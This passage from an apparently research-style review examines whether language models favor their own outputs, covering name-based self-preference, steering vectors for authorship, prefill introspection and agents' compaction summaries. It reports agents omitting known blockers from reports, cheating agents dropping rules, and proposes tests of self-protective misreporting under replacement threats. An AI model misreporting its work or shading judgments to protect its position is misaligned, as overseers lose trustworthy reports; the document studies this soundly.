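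The narrow conditioning account explains the result little better, because the line in the system prompt contains no praise for later text to agree with. Still, merely mentioning the name might make a model more likely to choose it for good words. As a control, Lehr and colleagues wrote "You are not ChatGPT" instead. This did not produce the same preference for GPT, and often strengthened the preference for the other model. However, the denial is also a statement about the model's identity, and may itself make the model less likely to choose that name. A more neutral control would state that ChatGPT is a language model trained by OpenAI, without connecting it to the model being tested.

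A simple explanation is that the models link "me" with good and, after reading the system prompt, link "me" with the assigned name. They would then link that name with good too, whether it was GPT, Claude or Kingo. To test the link between "me" and good, the researchers replaced the names with pronouns and gave the models no identity. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash both paired words such as "myself" with good words, and "not me" and "them" with bad ones. This result is less clear than the others, because "them" and a phrase containing "not" may attract bad words whoever is answering. If the models gave the same pairings when asked how a stranger would answer, the wording would be a likelier explanation than the models' view of themselves.

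Neither link requires a goal. The link between "me" and "good" might come from human writing, where people tend to describe themselves favorably, or from post-training that teaches an assistant to present itself as helpful and honest. Lehr and colleagues did not investigate where it comes from.

### A self that follows its label

The preference follows whatever name the prompt assigns, so the self in these experiments works much like the word "I", which refers to whoever is speaking. Averaging the scores under the true and false identities gives a rough measure of any preference for the real one. GPT-4o averages 47% against Gemini and 46% against Claude, while Gemini averages 51% against Claude and 77% against GPT. Only the 77% suggests a preference for the real name, and Gemini may just have had better associations with "Gemini" than with "GPT".

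This fits a preference that belongs to a character better than one that belongs to the underlying model, since the model's own preference should survive a change of character. But the false identity was easy to adopt in this test. GPT-4o could not reliably identify itself, so it gave up nothing by claiming to be Claude. A model that had learned its identity thoroughly in training might reject the false name, or use it while still favoring its real one.

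Lehr and colleagues argue that the models were not just playing a role. When they added an instruction to be neutral and unbiased, Gemini's preferences did not change and GPT-4o's weakened only slightly. They reason that a model playing a requested role should have switched to an unbiased one. But the instruction left the assigned identity in place, and a model can keep playing Gemini while failing to be neutral, as people often fail when asked to be. Lehr and colleagues also point to the pronoun test, in which they assigned no role. If Marks and colleagues are right, though, post-training supplies a role, the Assistant, which is present even when the system prompt is empty.

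The dispute matters more for naming the behavior than for predicting it. In both descriptions, the model represents who it is in the conversation, and this representation affects its evaluations. That is close to a self-model, but it concerns a name, not authorship. The model wrote none of the words in the task, and there was no correct answer about whether "joy" belongs to GPT or Gemini. A model could favor its name here and still judge its own patch the same way it judges anyone else's.

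### When the judgment has some content

The preference extended to companies. GPT-4o favored OpenAI over Google in 98% of pairings when the prompt identified it as ChatGPT and in 10% when the prompt identified it as Gemini. Reputation mattered more for the companies' chief executives, and the assigned identity shifted an opinion the model already had. GPT-4o favored OpenAI's Sam Altman over Google's Sundar Pichai in only 38% of pairings as ChatGPT and in 9% as Gemini.

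Lehr and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash for advice on realistic decisions. A job candidate praised one model and dismissed another, a security product used one model instead of its competitor, and a hospital considered a medical chatbot built on one of them. Both models rated each option on seven-point scales. When prompted to act as ChatGPT, GPT-4o gave the chatbot an average safety score of 4.77 if it ran on GPT and 4.61 if it ran on Gemini. When prompted to act as Gemini, its scores were 4.57 and 5.12. This was the largest effect of identity in the 12 comparisons. In 11 of them, the assigned identity clearly affected which option the model favored, but the two options often differed by less than a quarter of a point.

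In the word task, a model that only slightly prefers its own name can still give it every good word, because it must choose a name each time and has nothing else to go on. When the prompt describes a candidate or a product, the model has other information to consider alongside that preference. The modest effects on decisions are therefore a better guide than the word task to how a model might rate a patch. They are also closer to the slight favoritism that Anthropic found in its larger Claude models when they graded transcripts attributed to Claude.

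The API results raise a problem for experiments that label text with the names of real models. A judge with no system prompt may not correctly identify which name is its own. If it gives higher scores to a patch labeled "GPT-4o", it may only be responding to that model's reputation. Assigning the judge different identities while keeping the patch and label fixed would separate self-preference from reputation, because a change in the score could then come only from the assigned identity.

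Lehr and colleagues worry that more capable models could begin work on their goals with a bias toward their own operation. A favorable association could contribute to a goal of staying in operation, but their experiments do not show that it has. The hospital case could help test this if researchers told the model in some runs that a low safety score would end the chatbot's use, and in others that a high score would. Only a model trying to keep its namesake running should lower the score when a high score would end the chatbot's use.

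## Evidence from inside the model

A familiar style might raise a judge's rating directly, or only by leading the judge to conclude that it wrote the text. Researchers can't easily separate these cases using prompts alone. But if they can find where a model represents "I wrote this", they can alter that representation, keep the prompt the same, and see whether the rating changes.

### Activations, probes and steering

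A language model processes each token through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for that token, often several thousand long, called activations. They reflect both the token and what the model has computed from the text before it. Researchers can train a classifier, called a probe, to predict something from the activations, such as whether a statement is true. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it.

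Steering tests whether changing the activations changes the output. In the simplest method, researchers record activations for two contrasting sets of prompts and subtract one average from the other. The result is a steering vector, v, which points in a direction that distinguishes the two sets. If h stands for the activations at one token and v has length 1, researchers can strengthen or remove that direction:

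strengthened: h + αv

removed: h − (h · v)v

The number α sets the strength. If activations had only two numbers, with h = (3, 4), v = (1, 0) and α = 2, the first formula would give (5, 4) and the second (0, 4). The model then continues computing from the altered numbers.

If adding a vector changes a model's answer, that direction can cause the change, but the model may not normally depend on it. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), a study of biases in model judges, acknowledges this limitation in its own results. It also tested random vectors of the same size, which had less than about a tenth of the effect. This suggests that the steering did not work merely because any large disturbance changes a model's answers.

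### A direction for authorship

In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) looked for a direction that a small chat model uses to decide whether it wrote a text. (This is Nina Panickssery; Arjun Panickssery led the 2024 study of judges and news summaries.) When shown one text at a time, the model distinguished its own writing from human writing with 57% to 66% accuracy in three of four collections. The base model performed at chance. The chat model's own text usually had lower perplexity than human text, but its claims of authorship hardly correlated with perplexity.

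Ackerman and Panickssery built the vector from 290 pairs of texts, one by the model and one by a person, that the model had classified correctly. They varied which answer meant "I wrote it" and removed directions linked to simple differences in output, such as "Yes" and "No". Adding the vector around layer 16, about halfway through the model, could make the model answer that it had written every text, and subtracting it could make the model answer that it had written none. In one example, the steered model answered that it had written a news report about election lawsuits.

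Adding the vector at layer 16 had no effect on an unrelated yes-or-no task, so it didn't simply make the model agreeable. Removing the vector's direction lowered the model's rate of claiming authorship from about 50% to under 30%. The model therefore seems to use this direction even when nobody is steering it.

Ackerman and Panickssery also added the vector only to the tokens of a text, without altering the activations where the model gives its answer. The model became more likely to claim that text, and when it saw two texts, the change could switch which one it claimed. The vector therefore probably doesn't work only by pushing the model toward a particular answer.

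The meaning of the direction is less certain. The texts that activated it most were cheerful and conversational, while those at the other extreme were unpleasant or technical. The researchers derived the direction by contrasting the model's writing with human writing, and once they trimmed all texts to the same length, the model could barely distinguish its own from those of other chat models. The direction might therefore mean something like "this sounds like a chat assistant". However, it also corresponds to words such as "my" and "I", and its opposite to "their" and "other", which is some evidence of a closer link to the self.

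The study measured judgments of authorship, not quality, so it doesn't show that this direction affects ratings. To test this, one could add the vector to the tokens of a patch and ask the model to rate the patch's correctness. A higher rating would support both authorship inference and motivated defense, provided that a vector for cheerful style alone did not have the same effect.

### Steering against self-preference

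Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, tried to steer a model's preference for its own outputs. Llama 3.1 8B chose between its own one-sentence summaries of news articles and GPT-3.5's. Three models from other families then voted on which summary was better. Llama's preference for its own summary counted as justified if the majority agreed and unjustified otherwise.

The researchers built vectors in two ways. One method took the difference between average activations in biased and unbiased choices. The other used optimization to find a vector that made Llama choose GPT-3.5's summary in cases of unjustified preference. They did this once with the authors hidden and once with labels showing which summary was Llama's. For comparison, they also fine-tuned Llama to agree with the other judges. The table shows how often each method reversed Llama's original choice. An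 ideal method would reverse every choice in the first column of results and none in the other two.

| Method | Own summary, unjustified | Own summary, justified | Other summary, justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages, authors hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Averages, authors labeled | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| Optimization, authors hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Optimization, authors labeled | 23% | 78% | 83% |
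| Fine-tuning, authors hidden | 49% | 11% | 8% |

Three of the four vectors reversed 97% of the unjustified choices, but they also reversed between 47% and 93% of the justified ones. Barzdukas and colleagues suggest that self-preference involves several directions or has no simple linear representation. A simpler explanation for the results of the two vectors made from averages is that they just push Llama toward the other summary, since they reversed nearly all votes for Llama's own summary and left most votes for the other one unchanged. Such a vector could correct a biased vote without representing the cause of the bias.

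The labels are also doubtful. Human reviewers agreed with the three judges in 84.7% of the cases labeled justified preference but only 43.8% of those labeled unjustified, so many of the choices that the vectors "corrected" may have been reasonable. A control like the third-model comparison that Roytburg and colleagues later used would help test whether the vectors act only on self-preference. If they also changed Llama's choices between two summaries by other models, they would be affecting something more general.

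### An odd word in the model's mouth

A model could also recognize its own output by checking whether it had been about to produce that text. Lindsey (2025) tested this at Anthropic in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, using prefills. The user shows Claude a sentence, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly", and asks what word comes to mind. The experimenter prefills Claude's answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". The user then asks, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Claude usually replies that it was an accident.

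In other runs, Lindsey injected a vector for the concept of bread into Claude's activations while it processed the sentence, before the prefilled word. Lindsey computed this vector by taking the activations just before a reply to "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average for 100 other words. After such injections, Claude Opus 4.1 tended to accept the prefilled word as intended and invent a reason for it. In the "bread" example, it first said it had meant the word, then backed away from its own strange explanation.

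The visible conversation was the same in both cases, so changing Claude's earlier activations should have made no difference if Claude had judged the word only by rereading the text. Lindsey therefore argues that Claude uses what it computed before the word appeared, including its prediction of what the Assistant would say next. That prediction works much like an intention when the model is about to generate the text itself.

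Lindsey repeated the test with 50 random pairs of sentences and words. As a control for the disturbance caused by injection, Lindsey injected an unrelated concept. In another control, Lindsey injected the matching concept only after the prefill, while Claude processed the user's question. This did not have a similar effect, so having bread "in mind" when answering wasn't enough. Lindsey also checked that Claude could still copy the original sentence correctly during the injection.

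Lindsey graphs how often Claude disowned the word but does not state a single success rate. The reduction in this rate was significant within a limited range of layers and strongest slightly past the middle of the model. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest reductions, and many of the other Claude models showed smaller ones. The often-quoted success rate of about 20% comes from a different test in the same work, in which Opus 4.1 had to notice and name an injected concept.

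However, the injection might have changed how Claude understood the sentence rather than what it had intended to say. If the sentence now seemed related to bread, "bread" would be a sensible answer to the user's request, and Claude could accept it without consulting any earlier intention. Claude's ability to copy the sentence doesn't rule this out, because a model can reproduce words correctly while representing their meaning differently.

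Even on Lindsey's interpretation, a model can check whether it wrote a word by doing little more than comparing its prediction with the word that followed. Lindsey suggests that attention, which lets a model retrieve information from earlier tokens, could make this comparison. The comparison would give the model evidence that it wrote the output, which an outside reader of the conversation lacks, but no reason to favor that output.

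### Later tests of the check

The closest follow-up to the prefill experiment is *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026). G. and Lindsey asked Llama 3.1 70B to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, but sometimes prefilled the reply with "Haggis is". After answering, the model had to report whether someone had prefilled the beginning.

A model stores intermediate results for each token, which it can use when processing later tokens. G. and Lindsey replaced the stored results for the user's request with those from a request to describe haggis. The prefill now matched the stored request, and the model stopped reporting it. They tested this in the five subject areas where the model had reliably detected short prefills, giving the verdict "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. After the swap, the probability fell below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the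 fifth. When the model had chosen its own topic, a mismatched swap made it wrongly report a prefill. This happened in all eight areas tested, at least when the researchers made the swap at the right moment.

The swap could work even after the model had finished its answer, which suggests that the model makes the comparison only when it needs a verdict. But the stored results also contain the request itself, so the swap may make the model treat the request as being about haggis, which would make "Haggis is" a natural way to begin. To separate the plan from the request, researchers could use two wordings of the same request that lead the model to choose different foods, then swap the stored results.

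G. and Lindsey also found evidence of a second kind of recognition. Chat models were more certain of the next token when reading their own text than when reading other models' text. This effect seems to depend partly on an internal representation of how surprising each token is, since steering along it changed the model's certainty. That representation played no part in the verdict about prefills. Applying only the surprise-related part of the swap left the verdict unchanged, and applying the rest reproduced the swap's full effect.

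Familiarity and explicit recognition may therefore operate separately, which could explain why Ackerman and Panickssery found so little connection between perplexity and claims of authorship. It is unknown whether either affects ratings. If ratings depend on perplexity alone, asking a judge whether it wrote a patch would reveal little about why it rated the patch leniently.

Attempts to reproduce Lindsey's other test, in which a model must notice an injected concept, have had mixed results. Macar, Yang and colleagues report moderate detection rates and no false alarms in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found that large open models could detect that something was wrong but often named the wrong concept, favoring common ones such as "apple". A LessWrong post, *Emergent introspection does not replicate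 on Llama 3.1 405B*, reports no successes in 400 trials. The prompt may matter a great deal. In *Latent Introspection*, giving a Qwen model accurate information about how a model might introspect raised its sensitivity from 0.3% to 39.9%, with few additional false alarms. None of these results directly confirms or refutes the prefill experiment.

Without any injection, models notice some prefills and miss others. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave models prefills that contradicted their stable preferences on harmless questions, such as whether they prefer indie games or blockbusters. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of these prefills, depending on where they appeared, and never disowned an unaltered reply. Claude models detected more prefills when another model had rephrased the prefilled reasoning, so they probably rely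 partly on style. On coding tasks, GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim work as their own when it had succeeded than when it had failed. This looks like taking credit, but the models could also be guessing authorship from quality, as St. Amand and colleagues found with ordinary replies.

### Reasons for a hinted answer

Motivated defense would also require a model to favor a conclusion for reasons other than its accuracy. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) used probes to study something similar. They gave three small models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, and called a model's reasoning motivated if the model switched to the hinted answer. They excluded cases where the written reasoning mentioned the hint, so the remaining reasoning looked like an independent argument for that answer.

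Probes could predict these cases from the activations before the model had written any reasoning, with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing. In a comparison limited to answers that matched the hint, the early probes did about as well as GPT-5 nano after it read the full reasoning. Probes applied at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5 nano.

The results suggest that the written reasoning sometimes justifies an answer the model was already likely to give. But a probe might succeed by detecting the model's uncertainty, which makes it more likely to follow a hint. Mirtaheri and Belkin did not test whether the features their probes used cause the switch.

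Their definition of motivated reasoning also doesn't require a goal. It includes any switch to the hinted answer, even if the model simply trusted the source and failed to mention it. Defending a hint also differs from defending oneself. The hint came from an expert in one version and was a tag marking the correct choice in another. In both, the model abandoned the answer it would otherwise have given and argued for someone else's.

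The third version comes closer to self-defense, because the hint was an answer prefilled in the assistant turn. These hints changed the most answers. However, the user then asked the model to "explain your reasoning", which invites a justification of the answer, while the other prompts asked it to think step by step. Using the same request in all three versions would show whether the assistant turn itself made the difference, but the model would still have nothing to lose by changing its answer.

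### Finding a stake in the verdict

To show from a model's internals that it favors its own outputs in self-defense, researchers would need to find a representation of a threat to the model, its record or its position, and show that this representation makes the model judge its outputs more favorably. A representation of authorship, or of danger to other people, would not be enough.

The two replacement policies proposed earlier for testing a coding agent could also help researchers find such a representation. Suppose the company replaces agents whose patches get low ratings. The difference in activations between prompts that put the agent at risk and prompts that put another agent at risk might give a direction that represents a threat to the agent. If this direction affects the agent's ratings, removing it should make the agent less lenient toward its own faulty patch without changing its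 ratings of other agents' patches. If the company instead replaces agents that overrate their patches, removing the same direction should make the agent less strict toward its own patch. Removing a random direction should have neither effect.

None of the steering or probing experiments above varied a threat to the model and measured its effect on a rating. Failing to find a direction that represents the threat would not rule out a self-defense motive, because a model could represent the threat in a way that no single direction captures.

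## What each explanation predicts for agents that summarize their own work

An agent that summarizes its own work doesn't rate it, but it decides which of its failures the next reader will learn about. That reader may be the programmer, or the agent itself when its history no longer fits in the context window and it has to continue from the summary. Khullar and colleagues say they did not test this situation. Other researchers have studied mistakes in such summaries but did not look for self-favoring.

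### How compaction works

Suppose the coding agent has worked on the customer-export function for hours, and its context window is nearly full. The software that runs the agent asks a language model, usually the same one, to summarize the work so far. It then deletes most of the history and puts the summary in its place, which developers call compaction. In the version that Min and Chen (2026) describe in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, the agent continues from

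fixed prompt + summary + most recent interaction

The fixed prompt contains the agent's instructions and the task. The next time the window fills up, the model writes a new summary from the old one and whatever has happened since.

An error in a summary can therefore last for the rest of the job. If the first summary leaves out the header-only crash, later summaries probably will too, unless the agent runs into the crash again. If the summary contains the false statement that the crash is fixed, the agent has no record that contradicts it. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) points out that such errors also produce no warning. The agent's next steps follow from the summary, so they look sensible even when the summary is wrong.

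The agent also can't tell which statements in a summary came from a test or a tool and which the summarizing model added. Min and Chen collected 29 summarization prompts from widely used agent systems, and 21 of them contain a request for decisions or next steps. The resulting summaries mix records of what happened with plans and interpretations. The developers of one system, Hermes, put a notice before every summary telling the agent to treat the summary as background, not instructions.

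### What summaries get wrong

Most of the known harm comes from omissions. Chen, Pan and colleagues examined failures after compaction in agents that searched the web or fixed software bugs, using two open models. Roughly 90% of these failures came from omissions alone, and the rest involved false statements, with or without omissions.

In one case, the agent had three candidate answers to a search question and had partly verified the right one, Tom. The summary listed only the other two, and the agent never returned to Tom. In another case, the agent had finished removing calls to a function from one file and had instructions to leave a second file alone. The summary replaced these instructions with one to remove the function everywhere, and the agent broke the program. Neither error looks like self-favoring, since the first summary left out the agent's best result and the second misstated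 its task.

False or unsupported statements in summaries matter because agents act on them. Min and Chen studied runs of AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps. GPT-5.6 Luna both did the tasks and wrote the summaries. The researchers traced 35 failed runs to the action that caused each failure. In 29 of them, the agent was acting on a specific entry in a summary. What the apps had returned supported only 4 of these entries, contradicted 3, and neither supported nor contradicted the other 22.

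In one of these runs, a user wanted to send a friend the movie titles the friend had requested. The summary reduced this to a reminder to send the movie list, and the agent sent every title it had found, including some the friend had not asked for. In fifteen of the failures, the summary changed the meaning of the task in a similar way. In five more, it added a result that nobody had asked the agent to report.

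The figure of 29 out of 35 shows that agents follow their summaries, but they presumably do so in successful runs too. Min and Chen provide better evidence that the unsupported entries cause harm. When they had a second model delete these entries before the agent saw the summary, agents became 2.1% to 8.9% more reliable across repeated runs, depending on the benchmark and model.

Only six of the 29 failures might resemble self-favoring. In those runs, the summary carried forward one of the agent's earlier choices or presented a partial result as complete. The same failures could have happened in a summary of someone else's work.

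### The same errors in summaries of another model's work

*CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that agents can fail tasks they had solved before when they have to continue from a summary of their work. Twelve models summarized the beginnings of 200 successful runs. Claude Opus 4.8 had produced the search and coding runs, and GPT-5.5 Codex had produced the office-work runs. Neither was among the twelve, so no model summarized its own run. The agent that had done the original work then tried to finish the task from the summary, with as many actions as it had needed the first time. Without compaction, it had solved every task in three out of three attempts. With the summaries, it succeeded in 56.7% of cases on average, and in 68.5% when Claude Opus 5, the best of the twelve, had written them.

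To find out why, the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol list what the agent needed to know at compaction, an average of about 28 items per task. The summaries kept 69.1% of the items, left out 25.3% and distorted 5.6%. Some loss was unavoidable because the summaries were only a tenth as long as the history. The table shows how many failed attempts had a summary with each type of error. In over 90% of failures, the agent used up its actions, and the rest failed earlier.

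| Error in the summary | Meaning | Early failures | Ran out of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical omission | An important fact is missing | 47.8% | 48.8% |
| Factual distortion | A statement contradicts the history | 40.3% | 35.2% |
| Premature commitment | An open guess appears as a settled conclusion | 56.7% | 46.0% |
| Lost resolution | A settled question is missing or open again | 0.0% | 3.6% |
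| Progress or state loss | The account of finished and remaining work is wrong | 55.2% | 44.6% |
| Constraint or goal distortion | A target or restriction is wrong or missing | 25.4% | 24.3% |

These shares cover only failed attempts, so they don't show how often the same errors were harmless. But they do show that a model can turn a guess into a conclusion, or misreport what is finished, when the work is not its own. The same errors in an agent's summary of its own work are therefore not enough to show that it favors itself. The models could conceivably have mistaken the runs for their own, though, because a history of an assistant's actions looks much the same from one model to another. An experiment on self-favoring would have to control for this.

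An agent's summaries of its own work don't always lead it to overestimate its progress. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined the last decision in runs by MiniMax-M3, which wrote its own summaries. At the tightest context limit, the agent ended the task in 66.6% of samples with the full history, but in only 44.6% with a summary. If the summaries had exaggerated its progress, it should have been at least as ready to stop when using them. However, agents are instructed to include remaining work in such summaries, which may encourage them to look for more to do.

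Min, Wu and colleagues also restored the apps to their state at 590 compaction points and let the agent continue from each, with either the recent history intact or the new summary. The agent's first action failed about 11 more times per 100 with the summary than with the intact history. Everything else was the same, so this difference comes from the summary and not from the difficulty of the task. The same method could measure how much a favorable self-summary harms the agent's next action.

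### Why agents often do well anyway

Despite these errors, an agent's own summaries are often good enough for it to finish its work. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that reproduced research papers, rebuilt programs from scratch or trained small language models. It compared ordinary self-summaries with four alternatives, such as saving the full history to a file or having a smaller model write the summary, and none of the alternatives did better. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, starting compaction earlier also made little difference, although GPT-5.4 then went through far more summaries in each run.

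The agents could recover much of what the summaries left out because their work was still on disk. *CompAct-Bench* supports this explanation. Three quarters of the way through the coding tasks, the agent could finish 71.9% of them using only the files, with no history or summary. In the search tasks, which had no files, it could finish only 7.4%. A false claim of success should also do less damage in coding, because the agent can still run the program and see whether it crashes.

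But a benchmark score doesn't show everything a summary leaves out. In the program-rebuilding tasks, the prompt contained three rules against cheating, such as a ban on copying the original. On average, the first summary in a run was missing about one of these rules, and the tenth was missing about two. Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real sessions between users and coding agents. Summaries left out 6% of the users' requirements for what to build, but 37% of their instructions about what to leave alone. An agent can finish the job without these instructions, and its files don't contain them.

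Salle and colleagues noticed that the agents that cheated had started before their first compaction, so losing the rules could not have made them start. They suggest that cheating may instead lead agents to drop the rules, since an agent in the middle of breaking a rule may have little incentive to restate it. This comes closest to motivated defense, but conditioning would also explain the omission, because a history full of copied code makes a reminder not to copy a less likely continuation. Giving the same history to a model that had not done the cheating would help separate these explanations. If that model also dropped the rule, the agent's own interest would not be needed to explain the omission.

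Salle and colleagues come closest to testing a model's own summaries against another model's in their comparison with a smaller model. On the research papers, GPT-5.4 scored 0.59 with its own summaries and 0.43 with summaries by Claude Haiku 4.5, while Claude Opus 4.6 did about equally well with either. The GPT models may have found their own wording easier to work from, or Haiku may have left out things they needed. These scores measure how useful a summary is, not whether it is fair to the agent that did the work.

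### Obstacles missing from final reports

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* described two tests of the reports that agents write for people. In both, the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra had. They scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

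The overview of the system card, which Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, calls these obstacles "known". If so, the models did not overlook them, as an agent might overlook the header-only crash. A model can leave out a known obstacle because it has learned to write short, confident reports or because it wrongly judges the obstacle unimportant, though the section title "Blocker Deception" in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) suggests an intent to mislead. The comparison with GPT-6 Astra shows that the newer models omit more, but it does not show that they treat their own obstacles differently from another agent's.

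None of these findings shows self-favoring. Min and Chen studied models that summarized only their own runs, as did Min, Wu and colleagues. Chen, Chen and colleagues studied models that summarized only other models' runs, all of which eventually succeeded. To detect self-favoring, researchers would have to compare how the same model summarizes its own work and others' work of equal quality, using both good and bad examples.

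### Which failures each explanation expects to disappear

Changing the author label, the turn or the stakes should affect summaries as it would affect ratings. The five explanations also differ on which events a summary leaves out. In a longer version of the patch episode, the agent made a typo in its first patch to the export function and later corrected it. It skipped one test because a sample file was missing. It also noticed that a header-only file still crashed the function, wrote this in its notes and moved on. A good summary of this work could leave out the typo but should mention the skipped test and the crash.

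The familiarity account is about ratings, so it predicts nothing about summaries without an extra assumption. Perhaps a model more readily includes information that it finds easy to predict. A missing file is a common problem, so the summary would probably mention it. The header-only crash is more unusual, so the model might omit it or report it as the more common crash on empty files. But the model should omit an unusual success just as easily. If another agent's notes had a less familiar style, the model would omit more of that agent's failures and successes alike. Familiarity therefore doesn't predict that a model will leave out its own failures in particular, once the wording of failures and successes is equally predictable.

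On the conditioning account, the summary depends on what the history already contains. If the agent wrote "the export works now" after its last patch, the summary will probably repeat this and omit the crash, but it will probably include the crash if the agent mentioned it several times. The same words should have the same effect in another agent's run. Conditioning can also make a summary too negative. A history full of complaints should lead to a summary that leaves out successes, just as wrong totals led to more wrong totals in the running-sum task. Researchers could test this by changing the agent's comments while keeping the test results the same.

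Authorship inference matters most when it is unclear whether something really failed. Suppose again that 80% of the agent's patches and 50% of a stranger's are correct, and that a test always fails on a faulty patch but also on 20% of correct ones. After one failed test, the probability that the patch is faulty is

own patch: 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.56

stranger's patch: 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.83

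If the agent reports only faults that it considers at least 70% likely, it will report the stranger's fault and not its own. After a second, independent failure, the probabilities rise to 86% and 96%, and it will report both. It should report the header-only crash in either case, because it saw the crash happen.

An agent with a trained habit of favorable reporting would omit anything that made the job look unfinished. It would leave out the skipped test and the crash, but might mention the typo as an example of a problem it solved. It would do the same when reporting on another agent's work, if the request resembled those that trained the habit. It would probably omit more from a final report to a user than from notes for continuing the job, because such notes normally list open problems. A direct instruction to list every obstacle might override the habit, which would fit the effect of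 OpenAI's instructions in Codex.

Motivated defense makes a different prediction about the missing file. An agent protecting its record has a reason to hide the header-only crash, which is its own fault and which the programmer may never discover. But the missing file is someone else's fault, and mentioning it would excuse the skipped test. A defensive agent should therefore mention the file, unless it has already claimed that all the tests passed, so the omissions that OpenAI found look somewhat more like habit than self-defense. A defensive agent should also report another agent's faults in full.

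Motivated defense predicts that an agent will be more candid in notes only it will read than in reports to people, because concealing the crash in its own notes would not help its reputation and would make its job harder. The text-prediction habit predicts a similar difference because notes and reports have different formats. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could keep the format the same and tell the agent in some runs that only it will read the summary, and in others that its supervisor will.

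### A deciding experiment

Two models, A and B, could do the same jobs in an environment that the researchers control. At certain points, the researchers would make an action succeed in half of the runs and fail in the other half. For example, a file import might finish in one run and stop partway through in another. The successes and failures would then occur at the same stage of the job and matter equally to the result. Unlike editing the history, changing the environment keeps everything the agent writes about the event on-policy.

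The planted failures should remain unresolved, since a good summary can leave out a problem that the agent has fixed. Some should also be the agent's fault, because a failed import partly excuses the agent and so gives a defensive agent little to hide. The researchers could add real mistakes from the runs, such as patches that fail a test, and match them with similar mistakes by the other model.

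Each model would then summarize its own runs and the other model's runs, with the same prompt and the same limit on length. Having both models summarize both sets of runs would prevent a difference in strictness between them from looking like self-favoring, which was a problem in the study of draft revisions. The researchers would also vary three other things:

- The prompt attributes the run either to the model that is summarizing it or to another agent.
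- The run appears either in the assistant turn or as a transcript in the user turn.
- The summary has no consequences for the agent that did the work, or the agent loses its position if the summary lists failures, or it loses its position if the summary leaves them out.

With two possible authors, this gives 24 combinations. A judge that doesn't know the author or the condition would mark which planted events each summary mentions.

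The researchers also need to know whether the model understood that something had failed. They could ask it about the event in a separate copy of the conversation. The system that Chen, Pan and colleagues built allows a less direct check that doesn't draw attention to the failure, because the agent continues from the full history while a model writes the summary. If the agent next tries to repair the header-only crash but the summary doesn't mention it, ignorance is a poor explanation for the omission.

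For each set of runs, the researchers would calculate the percentage of failures and the percentage of successes that the summaries omit. The score is

score = (own failures omitted − own successes omitted) − (others' failures omitted − others' successes omitted)

Subtracting the successes removes the effect of brevity, because a short summary leaves out events of both kinds. Subtracting the result for other agents' runs removes any general tendency to leave out bad news.

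Suppose a model omits 30% of the failures and 10% of the successes from its own runs, and 28% of the failures and 10% of the successes from other agents' runs. The score is

(30 − 10) − (28 − 10) = 2 percentage points

This model tends to write rosy summaries of any agent's work, including its own, and leaves out far more failures than successes. A programmer should be about as suspicious of its reports on other agents as of its reports on itself.

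Now suppose the figures for its own runs are the same, but it omits only 12% of the failures and 10% of the successes from other agents' runs. The score is

(30 − 10) − (12 − 10) = 18 percentage points

This model reports other agents' failures almost as reliably as their successes, and omits failures mainly when they are its own. A study of self-summaries alone would find 30% and 10% for both models, so it could not distinguish them.

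The experiment would need many events to measure the score precisely. If events were independent, 500 failures and 500 successes in each set of runs would give a 95% margin of error between 6 and 7 percentage points. A score of 18 would then be clearly positive, but a score of 2 would be indistinguishable from zero. Events in the same run are probably not independent, so the real margin would be wider.

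The researchers should also publish the four percentages with the score, because different patterns can produce the same number. A model that omitted 12% of its own failures and 10% of its own successes, but 10% of other agents' failures and 26% of their successes, would also score 18. That model would treat its own successes and failures almost equally but omit other agents' successes much more often than their failures, which calls for a different remedy.

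### Why 18 points would not prove a motive

A score of 18 would show that the model treats its own runs differently, but the difference could have several explanations. The model might believe it is reliable and dismiss its failures as flukes, as authorship inference predicts. Training might have rewarded favorable reports only when the model described its own work, which would create a habit of reporting favorably only in the first person. The model's own runs might also contain more confident comments than the other model's, and conditioning on those comments could produce the difference.

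Researchers can test some of these explanations without changing the stakes. If the score disappears when they remove the agents' comments and leave only actions and results, the comments were probably responsible. Authorship inference becomes more likely if the score falls when the model learns that its earlier work was poor, and less likely if the score remains for failures that no one could mistake for flukes. But a habit tied to the first person and a motive to protect the model's record could both remain possible after all of these tests.

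Changing the consequences of listing or omitting failures would help distinguish the two explanations, as it would for ratings. If the model omits its failures out of habit, the score should stay near 18. If it omits them to protect itself, the score should rise when listing failures is dangerous and fall when omitting them is dangerous. For example, suppose the figures for other agents' runs stay at 12% and 10%, and the model still omits 10% of its own successes. A model protecting itself might then omit 42% of its own failures when listing them is dangerous, for a score of 30, and 6% when omitting them is dangerous, for a score of −6.

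Agents might also infer from the announcement what kind of summary the researchers want. The score corrects for much of this because the consequences always fall on the agent that did the work. The inference should therefore affect omissions about equally in both sets of runs and leave the score the same.

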